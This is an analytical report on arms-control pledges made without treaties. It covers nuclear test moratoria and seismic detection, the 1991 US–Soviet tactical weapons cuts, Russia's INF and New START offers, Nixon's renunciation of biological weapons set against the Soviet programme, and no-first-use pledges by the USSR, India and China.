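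The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to the organisation's head, Floyd (2026). It can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), from eleven days earlier, puts that at roughly 3% of the size of the Hiroshima bomb and says the network detected all six North Korean tests. A state that broke its pledge with an ordinary weapons test would be found out within hours.

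The size of the signal depends on the yield and on the rock. Seismologists often use a formula for explosions in hard rock in Central Asia,

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test would register about 6.1, a 500-tonne test about 4.2 and a 10-tonne test about 2.9. Small earthquakes and mining blasts of that last size are common, and only the nearest stations may record them.

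A government can also hide a larger explosion by setting it off in the middle of a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The gases expand into the empty space and press less sharply on the rock, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. SWP puts the reduction at a factor of at least 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a large cavity might hide an explosion of hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton. Larger explosions need larger cavities, which are harder to dig secretly.

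It can be hard to say whether a very small nuclear experiment counts as a test. During the 1958–61 pause, American scientists secretly carried out a few dozen experiments at Los Alamos that produced chain reactions, each releasing nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. The US government did not count them as weapons tests. They would violate the current American standard, because the United States and the other four established nuclear powers read the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which do not produce such a reaction, remain legal, and the United States has carried out 34 since 1992.

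Inspectors on the ground could settle many doubtful cases, but the treaty allows compulsory inspections only after it enters into force. Until then, the CTBTO can do little more than practise them. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an inspection exercise in Namibia.

### President Trump's order and the accusations against China

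On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just tested two nuclear-powered delivery systems, a cruise missile and a torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Within days the US energy secretary said that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions either.

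Rusten reports that President Vladimir Putin then ordered his military to draw up options for testing. Putin's spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium but match any American test. China said it was still observing its own moratorium and urged the United States to do the same. All three countries thus presented themselves as willing to refrain from testing if the others did.

Days after Trump's post, the United States cast the only vote against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the test-ban treaty. Reaching Critical Will records votes of 172 to 1 with 4 abstentions in committee, and 176 to 1 with 3 abstentions in the full Assembly. The American delegate said that several paragraphs conflicted with US policy or were under review, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

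The US vote against the resolution is a sign that American support is fading, but it does not withdraw the moratorium, because the resolution mainly urges countries to ratify the treaty. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, point out that the United States also voted no in 2020. They were more surprised by how few governments spoke up about the threat to resume testing. That silence is a worse sign than the vote if stigma is to deter the next test.

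The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide the testing. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. By the formula above, that matches an explosion of about 5 tonnes without decoupling. The State Department estimates 10 tonnes. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler 2026) gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for the ten documented Chinese tests of 1990–96.

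China called the accusations "outright lies". Its ambassador in Vienna, quoted by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), pointed to Floyd's first statement, which said that the CTBTO had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. But that statement supports China's denial less than the ambassador implied, because the CTBTO's network can't reliably identify an explosion as small as the one alleged. On 17 February Floyd said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could determine their cause from its data alone.

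SWP is more confident, placing the event beneath China's Lop Nur test site and arguing that the second signal could be the cavity collapsing after the explosion. If the cavity muffled the blast (decoupling), the yield would be 200 to 400 tonnes rather than 10, which SWP considers too large for a permitted experiment.

This argument is partly circular, because the yield is suspiciously large only if one assumes decoupling, which the argument is meant to support. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the two locations Floyd published are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also nearly 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out an explosion and the collapse of its own cavity. Estimates for such faint events can be far off, so these distances don't clear China, but the public data don't show that it tested.

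There are reasons for suspicion beyond the seismic record. Satellite images show years of building work at Lop Nur, including tunnels and boreholes, although the American and Russian test sites have expanded as well. The United States may hold unreleased intelligence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did. Since 2019, Washington has also accused Russia of conducting very small tests, which Moscow denies.

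All three countries could reduce the doubt by letting outsiders place neutron detectors near their experiments, which would show whether a chain reaction had occurred. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, but both governments declined. They may have had something to hide, or feared having to open their own sites in return. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking compliance and exposing military secrets applies here too.

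No openly declared or independently confirmed nuclear explosion has followed Trump's order. On 9 October 2026 the Arms Control Association said that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. SWP cites a Clinton-era presidential directive under which the United States should be able to carry out a simple test within six to ten months. Thirteen months have passed since the order, so either Trump did not mean an explosive test or something has delayed it.

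### Why the restraint has lasted

Pledges explain how the largest nuclear powers' halt in testing began. American, Russian and British tests had stopped by the end of 1992, almost four years before the test-ban treaty opened for signature. But pledges alone can't explain why the halt has lasted three decades. Moratoria collapsed in 1961, 1987 and 1995, and governments worded the later ones no more firmly than the earlier ones.

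The treaty helps explain why France and China stopped testing in 1996, but it can't explain why India and Pakistan, which never signed it, have not tested for 28 years. Its failure to enter into force and Russia's withdrawal of ratification did not lead to a wave of tests either. Its greatest effect may have come from its monitoring network, which makes large violations obvious even without a binding ban.

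Computer simulation is a strong explanation for US restraint, though a stronger one for why it has lasted than for why it started. Rusten notes that officials have certified every year since 1996 that explosive tests are not technically necessary. The American programme combines simulation with subcritical experiments and powerful lasers. The United States developed most of this capability after it halted testing, and because of the halt. Congress stopped the tests in 1992, before scientists had a full substitute.

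Simulation also explains restraint least well in the countries that most need test data. China had carried out only 45 tests by 1996, with poorer instruments, and India and Pakistan had carried out a handful. If simulation were the main reason for restraint, those countries should have been the first to resume testing.

Saving money is the weakest explanation for the US moratorium. The Energy Department spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year on its alternative to testing, according to SWP, and that money could pay for many underground tests.

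The strategic consequences matter more. An American test would free China to carry out its own, and China would learn much more from new tests than the United States, which has already conducted more than 1,000. Rusten and SWP both conclude that Washington has more to lose than Beijing from a general return to testing. Russia, with 715 tests, is in a similar position. The two countries with the most testing experience therefore have a selfish reason to continue the pause, whatever they think of their promises.

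China's restraint is harder to explain this way. China would gain data from testing, but it might also prompt American and Russian tests and a backlash from the many countries that support the treaty. France faced such a backlash when it resumed testing in 1995, even though it was a democracy with powerful allies. Stigma has had less effect on North Korea, which carried out six tests despite Security Council sanctions.

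The most likely explanation is that most nuclear states now think they would regret testing if others followed, and they have good reason to expect that others would. In April 2026, Floyd warned that a test by any country would start a "spiral", according to the Associated Press's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

Fear of prompting a rival to test deters large explosions much better than small ones, because a rival can't respond to a test it doesn't detect. If the United States wrongly concludes that China has been testing in secret, it could resume its own testing in response to tests that never happened. If the accusation is right, China has benefited from testing while other countries held back.

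## Matching US and Soviet cuts in 1991 and Russia's later offers to keep old limits

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union went further than a halt to nuclear testing, promising to withdraw and destroy thousands of deployed nuclear weapons, again without a treaty. These promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, mostly concerned tactical weapons, which are short-range nuclear arms meant for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, depth charges and bombs for fighter aircraft.

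### Eight days from announcement to reply

In a televised speech on 27 September 1991, *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1991), President George H. W. Bush said the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ballistic missile warheads. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He ordered strategic bombers off alert, along with the long-range missiles due to be eliminated under START, the treaty he and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed in July.

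These orders did not depend on a Soviet response, but Bush named the steps he wanted the Soviet Union to take in return. Osgood, by contrast, advised leaving the rival free to choose its response.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, matching most of the list and adding his one-year testing moratorium and a cut of 700,000 troops. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, kept by his foreign policy adviser, includes a Soviet summary that gives 2000 as the deadline for destroying artillery shells and tactical missile warheads. In it, the Soviets noted with some pride that their programme went further than the American one.

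Bush announced a second round on 28 January 1992, mainly affecting long-range weapons. Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, answered the next day by reaffirming Gorbachev's promises and adding to them. The table shows what the two sides promised for tactical weapons.

| Tactical weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all |
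| Land mines | None left | Destroy all |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None left | Move to storage, destroy half |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy a third of the sea-based weapons, store the rest |
| Bombs and missiles for other short-range aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Cut by half, and store the other half if the United States reciprocated |

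The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Bush (1992) reported on 2 July that the withdrawals were complete. By the mid-1990s the United States had fewer than 1,000 tactical warheads, and it finished destroying the surplus in 2003. Its total nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994, though some of that decline came from other decisions.

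Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 21,700 weapons, and recent estimates for Russia go up to 2,000. Even the lowest Soviet figure and the highest Russian one imply that five-sixths of the weapons have left service. Susan Koch, who worked on arms control for Bush, called the first announcement unprecedented in scale (Young, 2016, *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*).

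### Why Moscow answered so quickly

Both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and thousands of tactical weapons were in republics that were breaking away. Nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads made up most of the tactical weapons outside Russia, so a promise to destroy them gave Moscow a reason to collect them.

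Gorbachev also had his own position to protect. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) suggested that he responded so quickly mainly to show Washington that he was still in charge. The National Intelligence Council's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) judged that he intended his promises on long-range forces to keep nuclear weapons under central authority and to ease the republics' complaints about their cost.

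The CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges covered 75% of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons and doubted that he could carry them out. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, before he had time to. But Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised that month to send every tactical nuclear weapon on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992, and all three did so. This was probably the most valuable result of the 1991 pledges, since it left one country in charge of these weapons instead of four.

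It also helped that neither military still had much use for many of the weapons. Nuclear artillery shells were meant to stop a Soviet invasion through Germany, but the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance, had collapsed by 1991. Bush had already cancelled plans to modernise ground-launched tactical weapons, and he said the Joint Chiefs of Staff "wholeheartedly" backed his new steps. Congress and European allies also wanted cuts, and a White House official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the speech was "getting ahead of the curve".

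The two sides stopped matching each other's cuts when they reached aircraft bombs, which Bush called essential to NATO's security. Yeltsin offered to put the remaining half of Russia's air-delivered weapons into storage if the United States did the same, but American bombs stayed in Europe.

Finally, the two governments did not have to agree on a text. START had taken almost a decade, and Bush argued that new talks on tactical weapons "would only perpetuate these systems". He still consulted Gorbachev and Yeltsin on the day of his speech, and *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991) shows that, the day after Gorbachev's reply, Soviet and American delegations discussed how to carry out the pledges. This fits Bunn and Holloway's finding that successful reciprocal restraint usually involved talks.

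Russia would have retired many of these weapons anyway, because it was short of money and Soviet warheads had short service lives. The pledges probably had more effect on the timing, since Moscow had no other obvious reason to start such a large withdrawal within weeks.

### What the lack of verification cost

Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that nobody could verify the initiatives. The two sides did not even have to declare how many weapons they had at the start.

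That made Yeltsin's fractions almost impossible to check. Half of 12,000 weapons is 6,000, but half of 21,700 is 10,850, so even inspectors who could count every Russian warhead today couldn't tell whether Russia had destroyed the promised share without knowing the original number. The promise to destroy all artillery shells is clearer because a single remaining shell would break it, though proving a violation would still require finding one.

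Russia has said a little about its progress. In 2005 it announced that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory, in central storage. Two years later General Vladimir Verkhovtsev said Russia had cut tactical weapons by 50% in its air force, 60% in its missile defence troops and 30% on its nuclear submarines. These figures are close to what Yeltsin promised. Verkhovtsev said only that Russia had committed to removing the ground forces' weapons completely, without saying that it had finished.

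In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said Russia had not fully kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry replied that Russia had carried out practically all of them, and that they were goodwill gestures, not obligations. In June 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not publicly accounted for its artillery shells, mines, air-defence warheads or naval aviation weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, these concerns no longer appeared in the department's 2017 compliance report, but Russia had not published an account that settled them.

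Outsiders still disagree about how many tactical warheads Russia has. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an estimate of 1,477 from the Federation of American Scientists and an American admiral's figure of "up to 2,000" from March 2026. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an older estimate of about 5,390, but more than half of those warheads were in inactive storage or retired. A government that promises to withdraw a weapon may keep it in a bunker for years, and satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside.

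The uncertainty has also led to false alarms. Around 2020, US Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) finds that this increase has not happened so far.

Both countries have since moved away from parts of the 1991 pledges. In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, reversing the 1992 consolidation. He also said Russia had given Belarus Iskander missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Gorbachev had promised to destroy all nuclear warheads for such missiles, so any made for the Iskander would contradict his pledge.

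The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines and plans to field it by the mid-2030s. Bush had promised that ships would not carry such weapons "under normal circumstances". The Navy could keep to the wording of that pledge by storing the missiles ashore until a crisis, but carrying them on routine patrols would end the pledge.

### The moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

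Russia later made two pledges to preserve limits from treaties that were ending. The first concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it with the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres.

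Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. In September 2019 he wrote to NATO members and other governments asking them to make the same promise. NATO replied that the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. French President Emmanuel Macron thought the proposal deserved discussion but did not accept it.

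The objection was serious because, if Washington was right about the missile's range, a freeze would have left Russia with several battalions of the banned weapons and NATO with none. Putin partly addressed this in October 2020 by offering to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO reciprocated. He also proposed that NATO inspect Russian sites in Kaliningrad while Russia inspected American missile-defence sites in Europe. In January 2022 Washington offered a similar exchange of visits, but Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later.

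The United States had tested a ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks of leaving the treaty. In April 2024 it sent launchers for such missiles to the Philippines, and that July it announced plans to put longer-range missiles in Germany. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, blaming the American deployments. By the end of the year Oreshnik missiles were in Belarus.

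Putin's promise applied region by region, so American launchers in the Philippines would have released Russia only in Asia. For Europe, the ministry cited American launchers brought there for exercises and the planned deployment in Germany. Ukraine has said that Russia fired the 9M729 at it twice in 2022, when the moratorium was still in force. If so, Russia broke its promise in Europe well before withdrawing it.

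The moratorium did not spread to any NATO country, and there is little sign that it restrained Russia. It may have delayed larger deployments, but Russia was also still developing the Oreshnik during those years.

### Putin's offer to keep the New START limits

The second offer concerned New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces and provided for regular data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The table compares those limits with the last figures each country declared.

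| | Limit | United States, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

While the data and inspections continued, Washington could confidently judge whether Russia was complying. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the State Department's 2020 report found both countries in full compliance. After the suspension, a US report quoted in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* said Washington had lost "critical tools" for judging whether Russia was within the limits. Satellite images can be used to count silos, submarines and bombers, but they don't show how many warheads are on a missile.

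On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired, provided that the United States did the same and did not upset the nuclear balance in other ways. He did not offer to bring back inspections. President Donald Trump called it a "good idea", but the United States had not formally replied by 4 February 2026, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi, but the treaty expired on 5 February without one. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

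Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He thought Washington was in no hurry to do so. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw of the State Department denied that the two countries had a quiet understanding, saying "I know of no such agreement," RFE/RL reported.

Washington objected mainly to what the old limits did not cover. Yeaw's colleague Thomas DiNanno pointed to China's growing arsenal, new types of Russian weapons, and Russia's lead in tactical weapons, which he called an "intolerable disadvantage". That lead comes partly from 1991, when the two sides cut tactical weapons without a common ceiling or a way to count what remained. Russia has since refused to negotiate limits on tactical weapons, saying they offset the stronger conventional forces of the United States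 and NATO.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, argued for accepting the offer. She warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. A year's extension would also have committed Washington to very little, since it had no known plan to exceed the limits in that time. But without inspections, Washington would have learned little about Russian warheads from the promise, and Russia's last declared total was only one below the limit.

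### Force levels since February 2026

Neither country is known to have gone far beyond the old limits, though neither publishes the figures needed to confirm this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates Russia's total stockpile at about 4,400 warheads in March 2026, up from a year earlier. That total includes tactical and stored weapons, so it doesn't show whether Russia has deployed more than 1,550. The Bulletin also reports long delays in replacing Russia's intercontinental missiles and bombers.

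The best clue on the American side is the submarines. To comply with New START, the Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. Each submarine still had 20 working tubes in October 2026, according to *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a US Navy officer who wants more. Reopening the disabled tubes would add 56. If each held one four-warhead missile, the United States would have 224 more warheads than it declared in 2023. That would bring its totals to 1,643 warheads and 718 deployed missiles and bombers, both over the old limits.

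Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July 2026 that Washington was not yet talking about adding warheads. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, he also said Washington had confirmed it was ready to use its spare capacity and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

Ten months of apparent restraint is weak evidence that either side feels bound. Reopening missile tubes and loading extra warheads takes time, so a government that decided in February to expand its forces might have added little by December. Lavrov's condition still gives Washington a reason to hold back, because Russia has said it would respond to a US expansion.

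Talks have made little progress. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said Moscow saw no point in further proposals. The next month the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

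### Why matching worked in 1991 but not in 2025

Putin asked only that Washington not add any weapons for a year, which was much less than Bush's request that Moscow destroy thousands.

The 1991 pledges had no inspections either, so the lack of inspections can't by itself explain the different results. But Bush didn't have to know exactly what Moscow did, because he was giving up weapons that the United States no longer needed. He would have been content to lose most of them even if Gorbachev had done nothing. The New START limits apply to the weapons that both countries value most, so each side wants to keep the limits only if the other does too, which makes verification much more important.

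China also matters more now. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and each could respond to the other's cuts without worrying much about anyone else. American planners now want to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and some think the old limits are too low for that. Russia can't remove this objection by promising restraint. China has refused to join negotiations until the two larger arsenals shrink.

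Political relations were also improving in 1991, when Bush told Americans that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was "no longer a realistic threat". By 2025 they were getting worse. Russia had been waging a full-scale war in Ukraine for more than three years and had itself suspended New START's inspections, so Washington had less reason to trust its promises.

The urgency of 1991 was also gone by 2025. In 1991 every month of delay increased the risk that weapons would end up in the wrong hands, and both governments saw that danger. In 2025 the Trump administration evidently thought it could let the deadline pass and seek a better deal later. Putin's original offer would have run until February 2027, but the version Lavrov gave parliament has no end date.

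## Pledges outsiders cannot check: biological weapons and no first use

Governments can detect nuclear tests with seismometers and count missile silos in satellite images, but neither method helps much with biological weapons, because the same vats can grow bacteria for vaccines or for bombs. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is even harder to check, because a government could break it only in a future war.

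### Nixon's renunciation of 1969

President Richard Nixon made both kinds of promise on 25 November 1969. He said the United States would never use biological weapons, would dispose of its stocks and would limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. But he kept the country's chemical weapons, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. The biological pledge was unilateral and went further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their possession.

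Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons had little military value. Infected soldiers might take days to fall ill, the weather could ruin an attack, and a disease could spread to friendly troops. Nixon warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It also had reason to fear that poorer countries would learn from its research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

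Politics also mattered. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological weapons capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favoured ending it.

The announcement left open whether the pledge covered toxins, which are poisons, such as botulinum, made by living things. The Army could argue that they were chemicals, since they don't multiply or spread from person to person. On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended the pledge to all toxins, however they were made.

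The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. They included about 100 kilograms of dried anthrax spores, more than 300 kilograms of dried tularaemia bacteria, and fungi for attacking wheat and rice. Part of Fort Detrick, the main research centre, became a cancer laboratory.

Even so, the United States did not fully carry out the pledge. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, against the president's order. The amount was tiny compared with the Army's stocks, but enough to kill thousands of people. If the White House didn't know about it, Soviet intelligence could hardly have been sure that the Americans had destroyed everything.

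### From the pledge to the 1972 convention

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union objected because it wanted a single ban on biological and chemical weapons. Nixon backed the British approach, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

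The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined it. Nixon's pledge only partly explains the convention, since Britain had proposed a draft before he made the pledge. But the United States would have found it much harder to argue for the ban while it was still making the weapons.

The convention did not create a body of inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action against itself. American officials accepted this partly because they had already decided to give up the weapons whatever Moscow did.

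### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership made the opposite choice at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a new programme to between 1969 and 1971. Work began around 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the convention.

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928, using germs found in nature. The new programme used genetic engineering to make these germs more useful as weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. Its research on weapons against people had the codename Ferment, and a separate programme called Ekology covered weapons against animals and crops.

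Biopreparat was far larger than the programme Nixon had ended. From 1984 its institutes' top priority was to make germs such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. By 1987 Biopreparat could produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to, about twice the stock of dried anthrax that the United States had destroyed.

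Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this at the time. They learned much more after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

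Zilinskas recounts that the British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and that the public didn't learn Pasechnik's name until 1994. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it closed. Another senior Biopreparat scientist, Ken Alibek, defected later that year and supplied more details.

After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed in September 1992 to visits by American and British experts, but the arrangement broke down without giving them access to the military laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think Russia may have kept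 parts of the programme, but allow that the situation could be better than outsiders fear.

### What the renunciation achieved

Nixon's pledge ended a large American programme and helped produce a treaty, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. The treaty did not stop every smaller state either. South Africa joined in 1975 but ran a secret biological programme in the 1980s.

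The Soviet leadership apparently didn't believe that the United States had stopped, and the Federation's account describes this disbelief as a motive for the Soviet programme. An American operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about US weapons research may have strengthened it. Moscow had also been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that these accusations were all fabricated. So the American pledge was largely true, but it did not reassure the Soviet government, its most important audience.

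Disbelief only partly explains the Soviet decision. Zilinskas also points to Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen far behind the West's and who could win money for genetic engineering by promising the military new weapons. A more convincing American pledge would not have removed that motive.

Nixon's pledge to give up biological weapons made sense even if the Soviet Union didn't match it. His main reasons did not depend on Soviet restraint, and the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Giving up the artillery shells that President George H. W. Bush renounced in 1991 also made sense without a matching Soviet pledge. But it would have been a mistake to treat the Soviet signature on the ban on biological weapons as evidence that Moscow had ended its own program.

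### The Soviet promise of 1982 and the Warsaw Pact's plans

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only after someone else has used them. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made one in June 1982, in a message to a UN session on disarmament. NATO did not follow because it expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war in Europe, and its strategy included threatening to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks were breaking through. The Soviet Union was giving up much less, since it expected its side to have the stronger conventional forces.

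After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia became the weaker side in conventional forces, and in November 1993 it dropped the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. This suggests that the pledge depended on the conventional balance. Russia still made a narrower pledge in September 1994, when it and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. They repeated this promise in a 2001 treaty.

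Documents from former Warsaw Pact countries have added to doubts about the Soviet pledge. A 1964 war plan for the Czechoslovak front provided for 131 nuclear missiles and bombs in its opening strike. East German military files, which passed to the West German government on reunification in 1990, showed detailed preparations for using nuclear weapons early in a war. German officials concluded that these preparations included first use.

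The evidence is less clear for the years after 1982. The Czechoslovak plan is 18 years older than the pledge, so it can't show that Moscow broke it. A Polish exercise map from 1979 shows NATO striking first and the Warsaw Pact responding with nuclear attacks across Western Europe. Staff officers also plan for things that political leaders may never order. But a plan to strike just before an expected NATO attack would still be a plan for first use, and the Soviet military had long practised for that case.

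### India's qualifications

India proposed a no-first-use policy in a draft doctrine in August 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, and formally adopted it in January 2003. The 2003 version added an exception allowing India to respond with nuclear weapons to a major biological or chemical attack. In August 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had kept strictly to the policy but that the future "depends on the circumstances".

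The first change narrowed the promise, and the second gave Pakistan and China reason to think it might not last, though neither withdrew it. Pakistan has never made a matching pledge because it fears losing a conventional war to a larger neighbour, which is much the same reason NATO has not made one.

### Why some believe China and others don't

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances" (The Japan Times, 2024). It has repeated the pledge for 62 years.

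For most of that time, China's forces were consistent with its no-first-use pledge. It had few warheads and kept them apart from its missiles, which suited slow retaliation. An expert at the Carnegie Endowment (2015) still described China's policy as retaliating days or even a week after an attack. Mount (2024) quotes a retired Chinese general, Pan Zhenqiang, who argued that China "would need to greatly expand its nuclear arsenal" to abandon the pledge.

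China has since done that. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and by 2026 it had grown to about 620 warheads. China has also built about 350 missile silos. Pan's argument doesn't prove that China has changed its policy, because a state may need more weapons to be able to retaliate. But China's arsenal is no longer small enough to make the pledge convincing.

The wording of China's pledge also leaves room for doubt. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that Chinese officials have said privately that China could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider first use if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival.

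A Chinese military textbook from 2004 recommends threatening nuclear use in response to some conventional attacks, such as strikes on nuclear power stations or major cities, according to Cheng (2025) in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*. The textbook also upholds no first use. Its writers may have seen no contradiction, because the pledge to nuclear-armed rivals covers using the weapons but not threatening to use them. The analyst Gregory Kulacki suggests that the passage could be a bluff to deter conventional attacks.

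Those who trust the pledge can answer that first use would rarely help China. China couldn't disarm the United States, which has 400 land-based missiles and keeps submarines at sea. Aiming two warheads at each of those missiles would take 800, more than China has, and the submarines would still survive.

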